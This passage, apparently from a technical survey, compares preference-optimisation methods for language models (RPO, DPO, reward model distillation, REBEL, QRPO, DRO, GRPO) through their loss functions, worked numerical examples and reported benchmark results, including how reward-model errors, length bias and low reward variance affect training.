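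RPO pushes the implied gap upwards with a strength of $p-q$. A negative value in the table means that training narrows the gap.

| Implied gap | DPO, either pair | RPO, scores 3.6 and 3.4 | RPO, scores 3.6 and 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2.8 | 0.06 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.44 | −0.05 |

A finite target can still change the policy a lot if β is small. To reach the near-tie's target, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of 7.4 if β is 0.1 and about 485 million if β is 0.01. NVIDIA searched for β between 0.001 and 1, so how well RPO preserves good rejected responses depends heavily on β.

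Like other pairwise losses, RPO does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. A pair scored 4.0 and 3.8 has the same target as one scored 1.0 and 0.8, although both responses in the second pair are poor. NVIDIA separately filtered out pairs whose preferred response scored too low. That filter is a form of pooled selection, so unlike the RPO loss, it needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

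### Choosing and scoring the pairs

Language models generated more than 98 percent of the data NVIDIA used for fine-tuning. The prompts for the preference pairs included synthetic questions, real user requests and problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. Several intermediate models answered each prompt. For harder pairs, NVIDIA sampled all the responses from its best model at the time.

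When NVIDIA could check responses with a program or a known answer, it paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For other prompts, it first had a language model compare two responses in both orders and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. It later ranked responses by their Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores instead, because the reward model was right on 87 percent of RewardBench's Chat Hard items, compared with 54 percent for the language model judge.

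Taken literally, the RPO formula also uses the reward model's score gap for pairs labelled by a program. If the reward model scored the incorrect solution higher, the target would be negative and training would favour that solution.

### Six stages of training

NVIDIA aligned the model in six stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 code samples, then on 200,000 samples of general tasks. After that, it ran DPO on 160,000 pairs with strictly filtered preferred responses, followed by three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs with a looser filter. Each RPO round started from the latest checkpoint and used it as the reference policy. During both DPO and RPO, NVIDIA added a small supervised loss on the preferred responses to keep their probabilities from falling.

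| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, whole prompt | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

NVIDIA's claim that RPO improved every metric uniformly is true of the first round and of the three rounds combined, but the HumanEval score fell slightly in the second round and the MT Bench score fell slightly in the third. The HumanEval drop amounts to four of the benchmark's 164 problems.

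The largest gain is 16.5 points on IFEval in the first round of RPO. NVIDIA had built its instruction-following prompts from IFEval's templates, so the policy had trained on very similar tasks. The RPO stage also used nearly twice as many pairs as the DPO stage and a different filter. The table has no DPO run on the same 300,000 pairs, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the new loss.

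### Comparing the losses on the same data

Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA later made this comparison in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). They treat RPO as a family of methods that differ in how they measure the distance between the implied gap and the target. Using the KL divergence above with an infinite target for every pair gives DPO. Using squared distance with the same finite target for every pair gives IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), an earlier alternative to DPO. The family also includes SteerLM 2.0, which uses more than two responses per prompt.

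Sun and colleagues used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in place of a human judge. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several responses from an SFT model based on Llama 3 and paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random. They measured how often the trained policy's responses scored higher than the SFT model's on new prompts. Because the experiments treat the judge's scores as correct, this isolates how well each method optimizes a known objective, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the responses.

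In the table, offline methods train on a fixed set of responses, while online methods sample new ones from the policy during training.

| Method | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, offline | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO with KL divergence, offline | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO with squared distance, offline | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO with KL divergence, online | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RPO with squared distance, online | 77.9 | 78.5 |
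| RPO with KL divergence, online, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

Offline, RPO with exact score gaps from a perfect judge did no better than DPO, which used only the order of the responses. At 8B the two were within the margin of error, and at 70B DPO led by 3 points in a single run of each. However, Sun and colleagues tuned the multiplier $\eta$ between 1 and 100, and a large $\eta$ makes RPO behave much like DPO. With $\eta = 30$, even a gap of 0.2 has a target probability of 0.998.

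The choice of distance and the sampling of new responses mattered more. Using four responses per prompt instead of two brought no significant improvement. Repeating the process with a new reference policy helped, as it had for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. Over three rounds, the win rate of offline RPO at 70B rose from 75.9 to 90.3 percent. But the win rate of DPO at 8B also rose, from 68.0 to 83.0 percent, so the gains from repeated rounds aren't specific to RPO.

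When the policy generates its own response pairs, RPO with squared distance is the same algorithm as REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, which trained the best policy in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For two responses, the RPO update depends on the difference between the reward gap and the implied gap. REINFORCE gets the same quantity by subtracting the KL penalty from each reward and using the other response as the baseline. Several squared-distance runs crashed during training, but all the runs that used KL divergence as the distance remained stable.

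### Reward model distillation and REBEL

Fisch and colleagues call their version of gap fitting reward model distillation. Its loss is the squared difference

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_r - \Delta_\pi)^2\big].$$

The pairs need no preference labels, and developers can compute all the scores once before training. If the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. In practice the pairs cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the policy has to generalise from those.

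REBEL (REgression to RElative REward-Based RL), which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same squared loss in an online loop. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them, as described in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026). Training then fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the score gap, with the current policy as the reference. The updated policy writes the next pairs. REBEL doesn't need PPO's value network or clipping.

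Distillation helped little on clean data. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, Fisch and colleagues' distilled policy beat the SFT model in 65.6 percent of comparisons, against 64.2 percent for DPO, and the distilled and DPO policies each won 48.2 percent of their direct comparisons. However, the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, so it had no separate information about how much better one response was than another. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had this information because it was trained on people's ratings of responses.

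### Putting the score into the prompt

Zhang and colleagues keep the DPO loss and change the data instead. In one of their examples, they turn a pair of responses with scores of 9 and 8 into two training examples. The first response is preferred when the prompt specifies a score of 9, and the second is preferred when it specifies a score of 8. After training, the developer prompts the model for a response with a score of 10.

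Like SteerLM, this method writes ratings into the prompt, but SteerLM only imitates the response that matches the rating, while this method also trains against the other one. It also uses the scores themselves, whereas RPO uses only the gap between them. Preferred responses scored 9 and 1 are therefore trained under different prompts, while ordinary DPO reinforces both regardless of score. But the method sets no target for the policy's gap between the two responses in each new pair, so a wider gap always lowers the loss.

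On UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4 ratings, the method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 20.9 to 31.2 percent, while ordinary DPO raised it to 21.5. The model's Arena Hard score rose from 24.3 to 30.1 with the method but fell to 21.9 with DPO. The method trains on twice as many examples as DPO, but this doesn't fully explain the improvement. With half of the original pairs, and so the same number of examples as DPO, the AlpacaEval rate was still 29.6 percent. The method also reduced the probability of good rejected responses less than DPO did.

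GPT-4's scores may not have been essential. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the implicit rewards of the policy already trained with DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That policy had learned only from the order of the responses in each pair, but relabelling with its rewards gave 32.6 percent on AlpacaEval and 28.3 on Arena Hard, about as good as using GPT-4's scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on both orders of each pair under different requests.

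The method also works with several scores at once. Zhang and colleagues conditioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five of ArmoRM's predicted ratings and reached 56.6 percent on AlpacaEval. SimPO, a DPO variant that uses no reference policy, also trained on pairs ranked by ArmoRM and reached 53.7 percent.

### When the reward gap is wrong

A policy trained to match score gaps also learns the reward model's errors in the size of those gaps. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The policy's implied gap was 5.5 in favour of the correct answer, so the two gaps differed by 11.7. A loss of half the squared difference pushes the policy towards the wrong answer with a strength of 11.7, compared with 0.994 for RPO's KL divergence and 0.996 for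 DPO.

The objection is therefore much stronger against squared loss than against the version NVIDIA used. On a mislabelled pair, RPO never pushes harder than DPO, and it stops at a finite gap. DPO also gets the size of the gap wrong, because its target is infinite for every pair. If two responses are equally good but the reward model's scores differ by 0.9, the target preference probability is 0.71 under RPO and 1 under DPO.

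RPO gives large gaps more influence than small ones. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 2.8 pushes the policy almost nine times as hard as a pair with a gap of 0.2. If the reward model's large gaps are often wrong, as they might be when it scores confident-sounding nonsense highly, a few such pairs can outweigh many correctly ranked pairs with small gaps. Sun and colleagues' experiment can't measure this harm in offline RPO because its gaps were exact, but it does show that results depend heavily on the reward model. When they replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference data, online RPO at 70B won only 52.9 percent of comparisons, while offline DPO won 81.7 percent.

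To fix this, Huang and colleagues select pairs with a large reward gap and a small implied gap, ignoring the sign of both gaps. The bad example gets a low value of $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. GPT-4's labels matched the reward model's more often on pairs selected this way. The method can't catch an error in the reward model's label when the policy's implied gap is small.

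Fisch and colleagues respond to the problem by using several reward models. They look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference policy. For one reward model $r_i$ with optimal policy $\pi_i$, the largest improvement after subtracting the KL penalty is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_i)$. The worst case is thus the reward model whose optimal policy is closest to the reference policy. In training, they approximate this with

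$$\min_i L_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi_\theta) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the policy is drawn back towards the reference. If the set of reward models is too small, all of them may be wrong, and if it is too varied, the policy hardly moves.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with another reward model as the true judge. The longer summary won in 20 to 80 percent of pairs, depending on the training set. The five reward models in the ensemble were trained on subsets with different length biases. When shorter summaries won at least half of the time, even though the judge generally scored longer ones higher, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. The policy often ended up closest to a reward model with the opposite bias to the training data. When longer summaries won more than 60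 percent of the time, distillation from a single model did best.

This is good evidence that several reward models can correct a known bias, since Fisch and colleagues built the ensemble to vary in the property they had distorted. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run brought no improvement, probably because the checkpoints shared the same errors. Developers who don't know what their reward model gets wrong wouldn't know which property to vary.

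Sahu and Wells's robust version of REBEL minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. They model each observed score gap as the true gap plus noise with an average of zero. With enough data, squared error already averages out such noise because it fits the average gap, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for long answers.

One of their versions measures distance by KL divergence, which in effect gives more weight to pairs with larger losses. Suppose the policy's gap is off by 0.2 on three pairs and by 2 on a fourth. If the weights are proportional to the exponential of the squared error, the fourth pair gets about 95 percent of the total. The extra weight helps if the fourth pair represents a neglected group of users, but it makes the error worse if the reward model got that pair's gap wrong.

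Sahu and Wells report that their methods outperform earlier methods, both robust and ordinary, on combinations of ArmoRM's objectives not used in training. A new combination represents a change in what users want, such as more emphasis on honesty and less on detail. Errors in ArmoRM's scores, such as too high an honesty score for a dishonest answer, are a different problem, and the result is only weak evidence that the methods can handle them.

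## Quantile Reward Policy Optimization: training on single scored responses

RPO, reward model distillation and REBEL all use the gap between two scores, so they need two responses to the same prompt. Much human feedback, such as a user's thumbs-up or an annotator's rating from 0 to 4, covers only one response. PPO can learn from a single score, but it has to sample new responses from the policy during training. Offline methods are simpler to run, but most learn from pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduced QRPO, an offline method that learns from one scored response at a time.

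### The constant that cancels in a pair

Under the KL-regularised objective, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

The left side measures how much more likely the response should become. The right side is the response's score minus a normalising constant, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO and REBEL can ignore the constant because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With a single response it remains, and the response's probability should rise if its score is above the constant and fall if it is below.

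Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives only two responses to a prompt, each half the time. If their scores are 4 and 3, the constant is 3.62, and the probability of the response scored 3 should fall from 50 to 27 percent. If the scores are 3 and 1, the constant is 2.43, and the probability of the response scored 3 should rise from 50 to 88 percent. Whether a response should become more or less likely therefore depends on what else the reference policy might write, as well as on the response's own score.

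A real language model has too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$ by summing over them all. $Z(x)$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's responses, but estimating that average from a sample works poorly when β is 0.1. A response that scores one point higher then counts about 22,000 times as much, so the average depends on rare, excellent responses that the sample probably misses. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, more than $10^{40}$.

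The difficulty depends on the spread of the scores relative to β. If the standard deviation were 0.03 instead of 1, a few dozen samples would be enough, but the optimal policy would then barely differ from the reference policy. Estimating the constant directly is therefore hardest when training is meant to change the policy a lot.

### Ranks instead of scores

QRPO avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

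$$R_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big].$$

If there are no ties, a tenth of the reference policy's responses have quantiles above 0.9, another tenth have quantiles between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. The quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original scores looked like. The sum over all responses then becomes an easy integral:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

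For β = 0.1, $Z_q$ is about 2,202 and the constant $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77. This is the break-even quantile. Training raises the probability of responses above it and lowers the probability of those below it, so only the top 23 percent of the reference policy's own responses become more likely. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation for the optimal policy:

$$L_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

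Before training, the developer samples some responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scores them. If a training response scores at least as high as 18 of 20 sampled responses, its quantile is 0.9. With β = 0.1, QRPO raises the training response's probability to 3.7 times its value under the reference policy, and no higher. The table gives this target factor for other quantiles and for a smaller β.

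| Quantile | Target factor, β = 0.1 | Target factor, β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | Nearly 0 |

No response should become more than about 1/β times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues compare the optimal policy to sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses from the reference policy and keeping the best, or the best of 11 when β = 0.1.

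The quantile still has to be estimated, but its estimate is much less noisy than that of $Z(x)$. With 20 reference responses, the estimate of a true quantile of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.07. With a single reference response, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. It is still right on average, and minimizing squared error fits the average, so the network can in principle smooth out the noise across similar prompts.

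### Experiments with ArmoRM scores

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. They trained 225 policies with each method, most of them for general chat. The chat policies started from Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT or Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and used prompts from UltraFeedback or from Magpie-Air, a set of 98,000 synthetic prompts with responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried each method with nine settings of learning rate and β and six ways of preparing the data, such as using the dataset's responses or sampling new ones from the starting policy.

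ArmoRM, which combines 19 predicted ratings into one score, supplied nearly all the rewards for chat. QRPO and REBEL trained on its scores, while DPO and SimPO trained on pairs of responses ranked by those scores. The exception was UltraFeedback's original pairs, which GPT-4 had labelled. However, the best DPO and SimPO policies for that dataset trained on newly sampled responses labelled by ArmoRM.

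Because SimPO uses no reference policy, it does not aim for the solution of the KL-regularised objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its implicit reward as the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. The preference probability that training maximises is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\right),$$

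where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. A 100-token response with a total of −60 is more likely than a 200-token response with a total of −100, but the longer one has the better average, −0.5 compared with −0.6.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for chat, and the average share of test cases passed on LeetCode programming problems.

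| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO has the highest score, or ties for it, in every column. But its lead over SimPO in chat is at most 2.8 points, and the reported errors cover only uncertainty in the evaluation, because Matrenok and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat each training run. With Mistral, the methods are so close that another run could change their order. QRPO's largest lead is with Llama on UltraFeedback, where the training text also differed. Its best policy learned from the dataset's own responses, while the best DPO,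 SimPO and REBEL policies learned from responses written by the starting policy.

For LeetCode, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, and the other methods again trained on pairs. QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on about 114 test problems, but the two were nearly level on a validation set of the same size, at 31.6 and 31.7 percent. QRPO's advantage over SimPO and REBEL was larger and more convincing.

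REBEL's results are the best evidence on whether the size of score gaps helps, because REBEL fits the gaps between ArmoRM's scores, while DPO uses only which response scored higher. REBEL didn't beat DPO by more than the margin of error in any of the four chat comparisons, and it did clearly worse in one. Sun and colleagues had found much the same for offline RPO. QRPO's lead over DPO is therefore weak evidence that a policy benefits from scores that keep their original size, especially since QRPO doesn't preserve that size.

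### One reference response and a very small β

The theory suggests that QRPO has a clear advantage over methods that train on pairs, such as DPO. If a stronger model wrote both responses in a pair, both may be better than what the policy usually writes. DPO may still lower the probability of both, whereas QRPO can raise both. In one run with β = 0.1, where the break-even quantile is 0.77, the preferred responses in the training data had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. As predicted, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

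However, the best chat policies came from much smaller values of β, between 0.0003 and 0.003. At 0.0003, the break-even quantile is 0.998, so training lowers the probability of almost every response in the data. It lowers the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones, and the policy has to generalise to better text that the data don't contain. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that nothing controls where the removed probability goes. They saw policies improve quickly in this regime and later deteriorate sharply, and they advise against it for models that must handle many kinds of task.

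For such models they recommend a larger β and several rounds, with the latest policy as the new reference policy each time. In theory, ten rounds with β = 0.1 and the same reward lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.01, but each round can use fresh responses. Updating the reference policy also keeps the quantiles informative as the policy improves, because all responses that score higher than the 20 reference responses get a quantile of 1, however much their scores differ.

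The Magpie-Air runs also used only one reference response per prompt, so every quantile was 0 or 1. With the β of 0.0003 used for the best Llama policy, training initially pushes down the probability of a response that loses to its reference response with a strength of 0.998, and pushes up the probability of one that wins with a strength of 0.002. Almost all of the initial training signal therefore comes from lowering the probability of responses that lost one comparison. Although the loss contains one response at a time, the reward for that response depends on a comparison with another response, and ArmoRM's scores only determine which of the two wins.

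Using more reference responses helped when the reference policy had written the training responses. When a stronger model had written them, one to three reference responses worked nearly as well as many, probably because most of the stronger model's responses score higher than nearly everything the reference policy writes.

### Do direct scores reduce length bias?

Matrenok and colleagues report that policies trained on ArmoRM's scores were less biased towards length than policies trained on preferences derived from those scores. They compared the length of each new response by a trained policy with the lengths of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. They also computed its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely training had made the response. With Llama on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher implicit rewards under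 DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO and REBEL.

*SimPO* (2024) claims strong results without exploiting length bias. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's on average, but SimPO's policy still favoured the longer ones among its own responses about as strongly as DPO did.

Converting scores into preferences could introduce length bias even when the scores have none on average. Suppose the longer response scores 0.01 higher in three pairs and 0.03 lower in a fourth. The average gap is zero, but three of the four labels favor the longer response. REBEL trains on the size of the gaps, so it can preserve the balance, while DPO uses only the labels. This fits the explanation proposed by Matrenok and colleagues that the binary preferences lose ArmoRM's correction for length.

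That explanation works less well for QRPO, whose policy in this comparison learned from quantiles of 0 and 1, which discard the size of the score gaps just as preferences do. The loss function is another possible cause, because QRPO and REBEL both use squared error with a finite target, while DPO and SimPO always reward a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Training REBEL on the same pairs with every score gap set to the same number would separate the two causes. If the length bias stayed low, the loss would be responsible, whereas a return of the bias would mean that the score gaps had kept it low.

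A policy can also write long responses even when length and implicit reward are only weakly linked. The QRPO policy that started from Llama and trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length and 49.8 percent after it, while SimPO's rate rose from 39.2 to 47.0. QRPO's large drop suggests that its policy wrote much longer answers. ArmoRM is part of the problem, since Matrenok and colleagues found that it still gave higher scores to longer text when that text was unlike the UltraFeedback responses used to correct the model.

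### Learning the constant

Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO, keeps the original reward and learns the constant with a neural network. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a policy and a value function $V(x)$ together on the loss

$$L_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

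In DRO, the optimal policy together with $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$ is provably the only solution if the data cover every response that the reference policy could write. PPO's value function only reduces noise, but DRO's affects which policy is best, because the responses come from a fixed dataset. If β is 0.1 and $V(x)$ is 0.1 too low for some prompt, the target probability of every response to that prompt is 2.7 times too high.

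With only one response per prompt, the data can't show whether a high score reflects a good response or an easy prompt. A sufficiently flexible value function could memorise the score for every prompt, which would reduce the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO therefore relies on the value function generalising between similar prompts, or on the dataset having several responses to each prompt, as UltraFeedback does.

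Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 language models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They shifted and rescaled all rewards together to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which preserves the relative size of the gaps between rewards and the differences between prompts. Google's PaLM 2 judged the responses. DRO beat the supervised starting policy in 78.9 percent of comparisons for the smaller model and 81.5 percent for the larger one.

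DRO won 63.4 and 57.5 percent of comparisons against Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. KTO received less information because Richemond and colleagues turned each score into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, depending on whether it was above the average of its training batch. DRO's advantage could therefore come as much from the more detailed reward as from a better loss. They did not compare DRO with DPO on pairs built from the same scores.

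The value function also adds computation and can hurt performance if set up poorly. In shorter runs with the smaller model, separate networks for the policy and the value function gave a win rate of 76.6 percent against the starting policy, while sharing one network reduced it to between 55 and 58 percent. QRPO doesn't need this second network, but it requires sampling and scoring reference responses.

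### Single responses without absolute ratings

QRPO learns from single responses, but it converts each response's absolute rating into a quantile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reference responses to one prompt are rated between 0 and 1 and those to another between 3 and 4. A response rated above 90 percent of the reference responses gets the same quantile for either prompt, even though it would be poor for the first and excellent for the second. The table compares the effects of changing all the scores for one prompt, including those of the reference responses.

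| Method | Responses per loss term | Add 5 to all scores | Double all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO with converted pairs | Two | No change | No change |
| REBEL | Two | No change | Larger target gap |
| QRPO | One | No change | No change |
| DRO | One | New constant, same optimal policy | Different optimal policy |

QRPO's targets depend only on the order of the scores, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would work just as well as a regression model that ranks the responses the same way. ArmoRM's unusually small score gaps don't affect QRPO either, but because of them Matrenok and colleagues had to try values of β as low as 0.000001 for REBEL.

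QRPO can apply a further function to the quantiles, for example to give the rewards a bell-shaped distribution, and still compute the constant exactly. But the developer chooses one function for all prompts, so it can't restore the raters' scale or show that responses to one prompt differ in quality more than responses to another.

Raw human ratings also have many ties, which break the assumption that quantiles are evenly spread. Suppose 16 of 20 reference responses are rated 3 and the other four are rated 4. A response rated 3 gets a quantile of 0.8, so with β = 0.1 it passes the break-even point of 0.77 and gains probability, even though no reference response is rated lower. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for rewards with only a few possible values. In this example, it raises the break-even point to 0.88, so responses rated 3 lose probability and those rated 4 gain it.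 They have not tested this version, which a developer would need to train directly on ratings from 0 to 4.

DRO is closer than QRPO to training on absolute ratings because the distance between a 3 and a 4 affects its optimal policy. But raising all of a prompt's ratings by the same amount changes only $V(x)$. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments because it trains two networks and has no open implementation, so it isn't known whether keeping the rating scale makes up for the difficulty of learning $V(x)$. Training DRO and QRPO on the same human ratings, with several responses per prompt and the same policy, would test this directly.

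## Reinforcement learning on absolute scores: compressed scores and over-optimisation

Unlike DRO and QRPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline sample new responses from the policy as it changes. Both subtract an average of the scores for the same prompt, so only the differences between scores matter. GRPO also divides by the scores' standard deviation, which removes the scale of those differences. This division matters most when the scores for a prompt lie close together, as a regression model's scores often do.

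### What GRPO does to a rating

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean, 2.5, from its score and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.118. If the scores are instead 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation are both 100 times smaller, so the advantages are the same. REINFORCE only subtracts the average of the other three scores, so its advantages are 100 times smaller.

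| Scores | Advantages, GRPO | Advantages, leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2.00, −0.67, 0.67, 2.00 |
| 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.020, −0.007, 0.007, 0.020 |
| 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 4.00 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 | −0.34, −0.33, −0.31, 0.98 |

With GRPO, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose scores aren't all equal. Each such prompt therefore has about the same influence on the policy, whether the reward model's scores for the responses differ widely or barely at all. For a regression model this discards useful information, because when scores are nearly equal, the model's ranking of the responses is often unreliable.

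Random scoring errors do limited harm here. If four responses are equally good, the errors produce full-sized advantages in random directions, which mostly cancel over many groups and only slow training down. A consistent bias doesn't cancel, because it favours the same kind of response each time. For example, if a model scores answers with bullet points 0.01 higher, and two of four otherwise equal answers have them, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Leave-one-out advantages for the same scores are only about ±0.007.

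A fixed rating scale probably makes the problem worse as training succeeds. Once most responses deserve a 4, the predicted scores cluster near the top of the scale, and error accounts for more of the remaining differences between them.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Keeping the unit has its own cost, because a policy barely learns from scores that barely differ. Suppose a policy writes only two responses to a prompt, and the reward model correctly scores the better one higher by $g$. If the policy writes the better response with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, the expected score is $gp$ plus a constant, and its slope with respect to the parameter $\theta$ is

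$$g\,p(1-p).$$

When the two responses are equally likely, the slope is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. The ranking is perfect in both cases, but the first update is a hundred times smaller when the gap is 0.01.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define the reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Let $V$ be its average over the training prompts at the start of training. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount then takes time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound holds whether one measures progress by the reward model or by true quality, and the reward model's accuracy doesn't appear in it.

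Multiplying every score by 100 would raise the variance without improving the model, so Razin and colleagues first put all reward models on the same overall scale. A model's variance on a policy's responses then depends on which responses it scores differently. For example, a model that gives gibberish 0 and every fluent answer between 0.90 and 0.91 has a wide overall range, but its scores barely vary across the responses of a competent policy.

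Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's score as the true quality in their experiments. They trained five Bradley-Terry models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, rather than from UltraFeedback. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gives a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. The table shows five of the seven reward models.

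| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Bradley-Terry, all from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

They then trained the policy on each model's scores with leave-one-out REINFORCE. The squeezed model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the Bradley-Terry models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation doesn't support a general conclusion, because it comes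 from a handful of models and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate but improve the policy slowly.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. With the Bradley-Terry models, true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall. A second experiment, with four released reward models, also shows that high variance alone isn't enough. The model with the highest variance for every policy had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4. The scores it gave rose the most, but ArmoRM's scores didn't rise to match.

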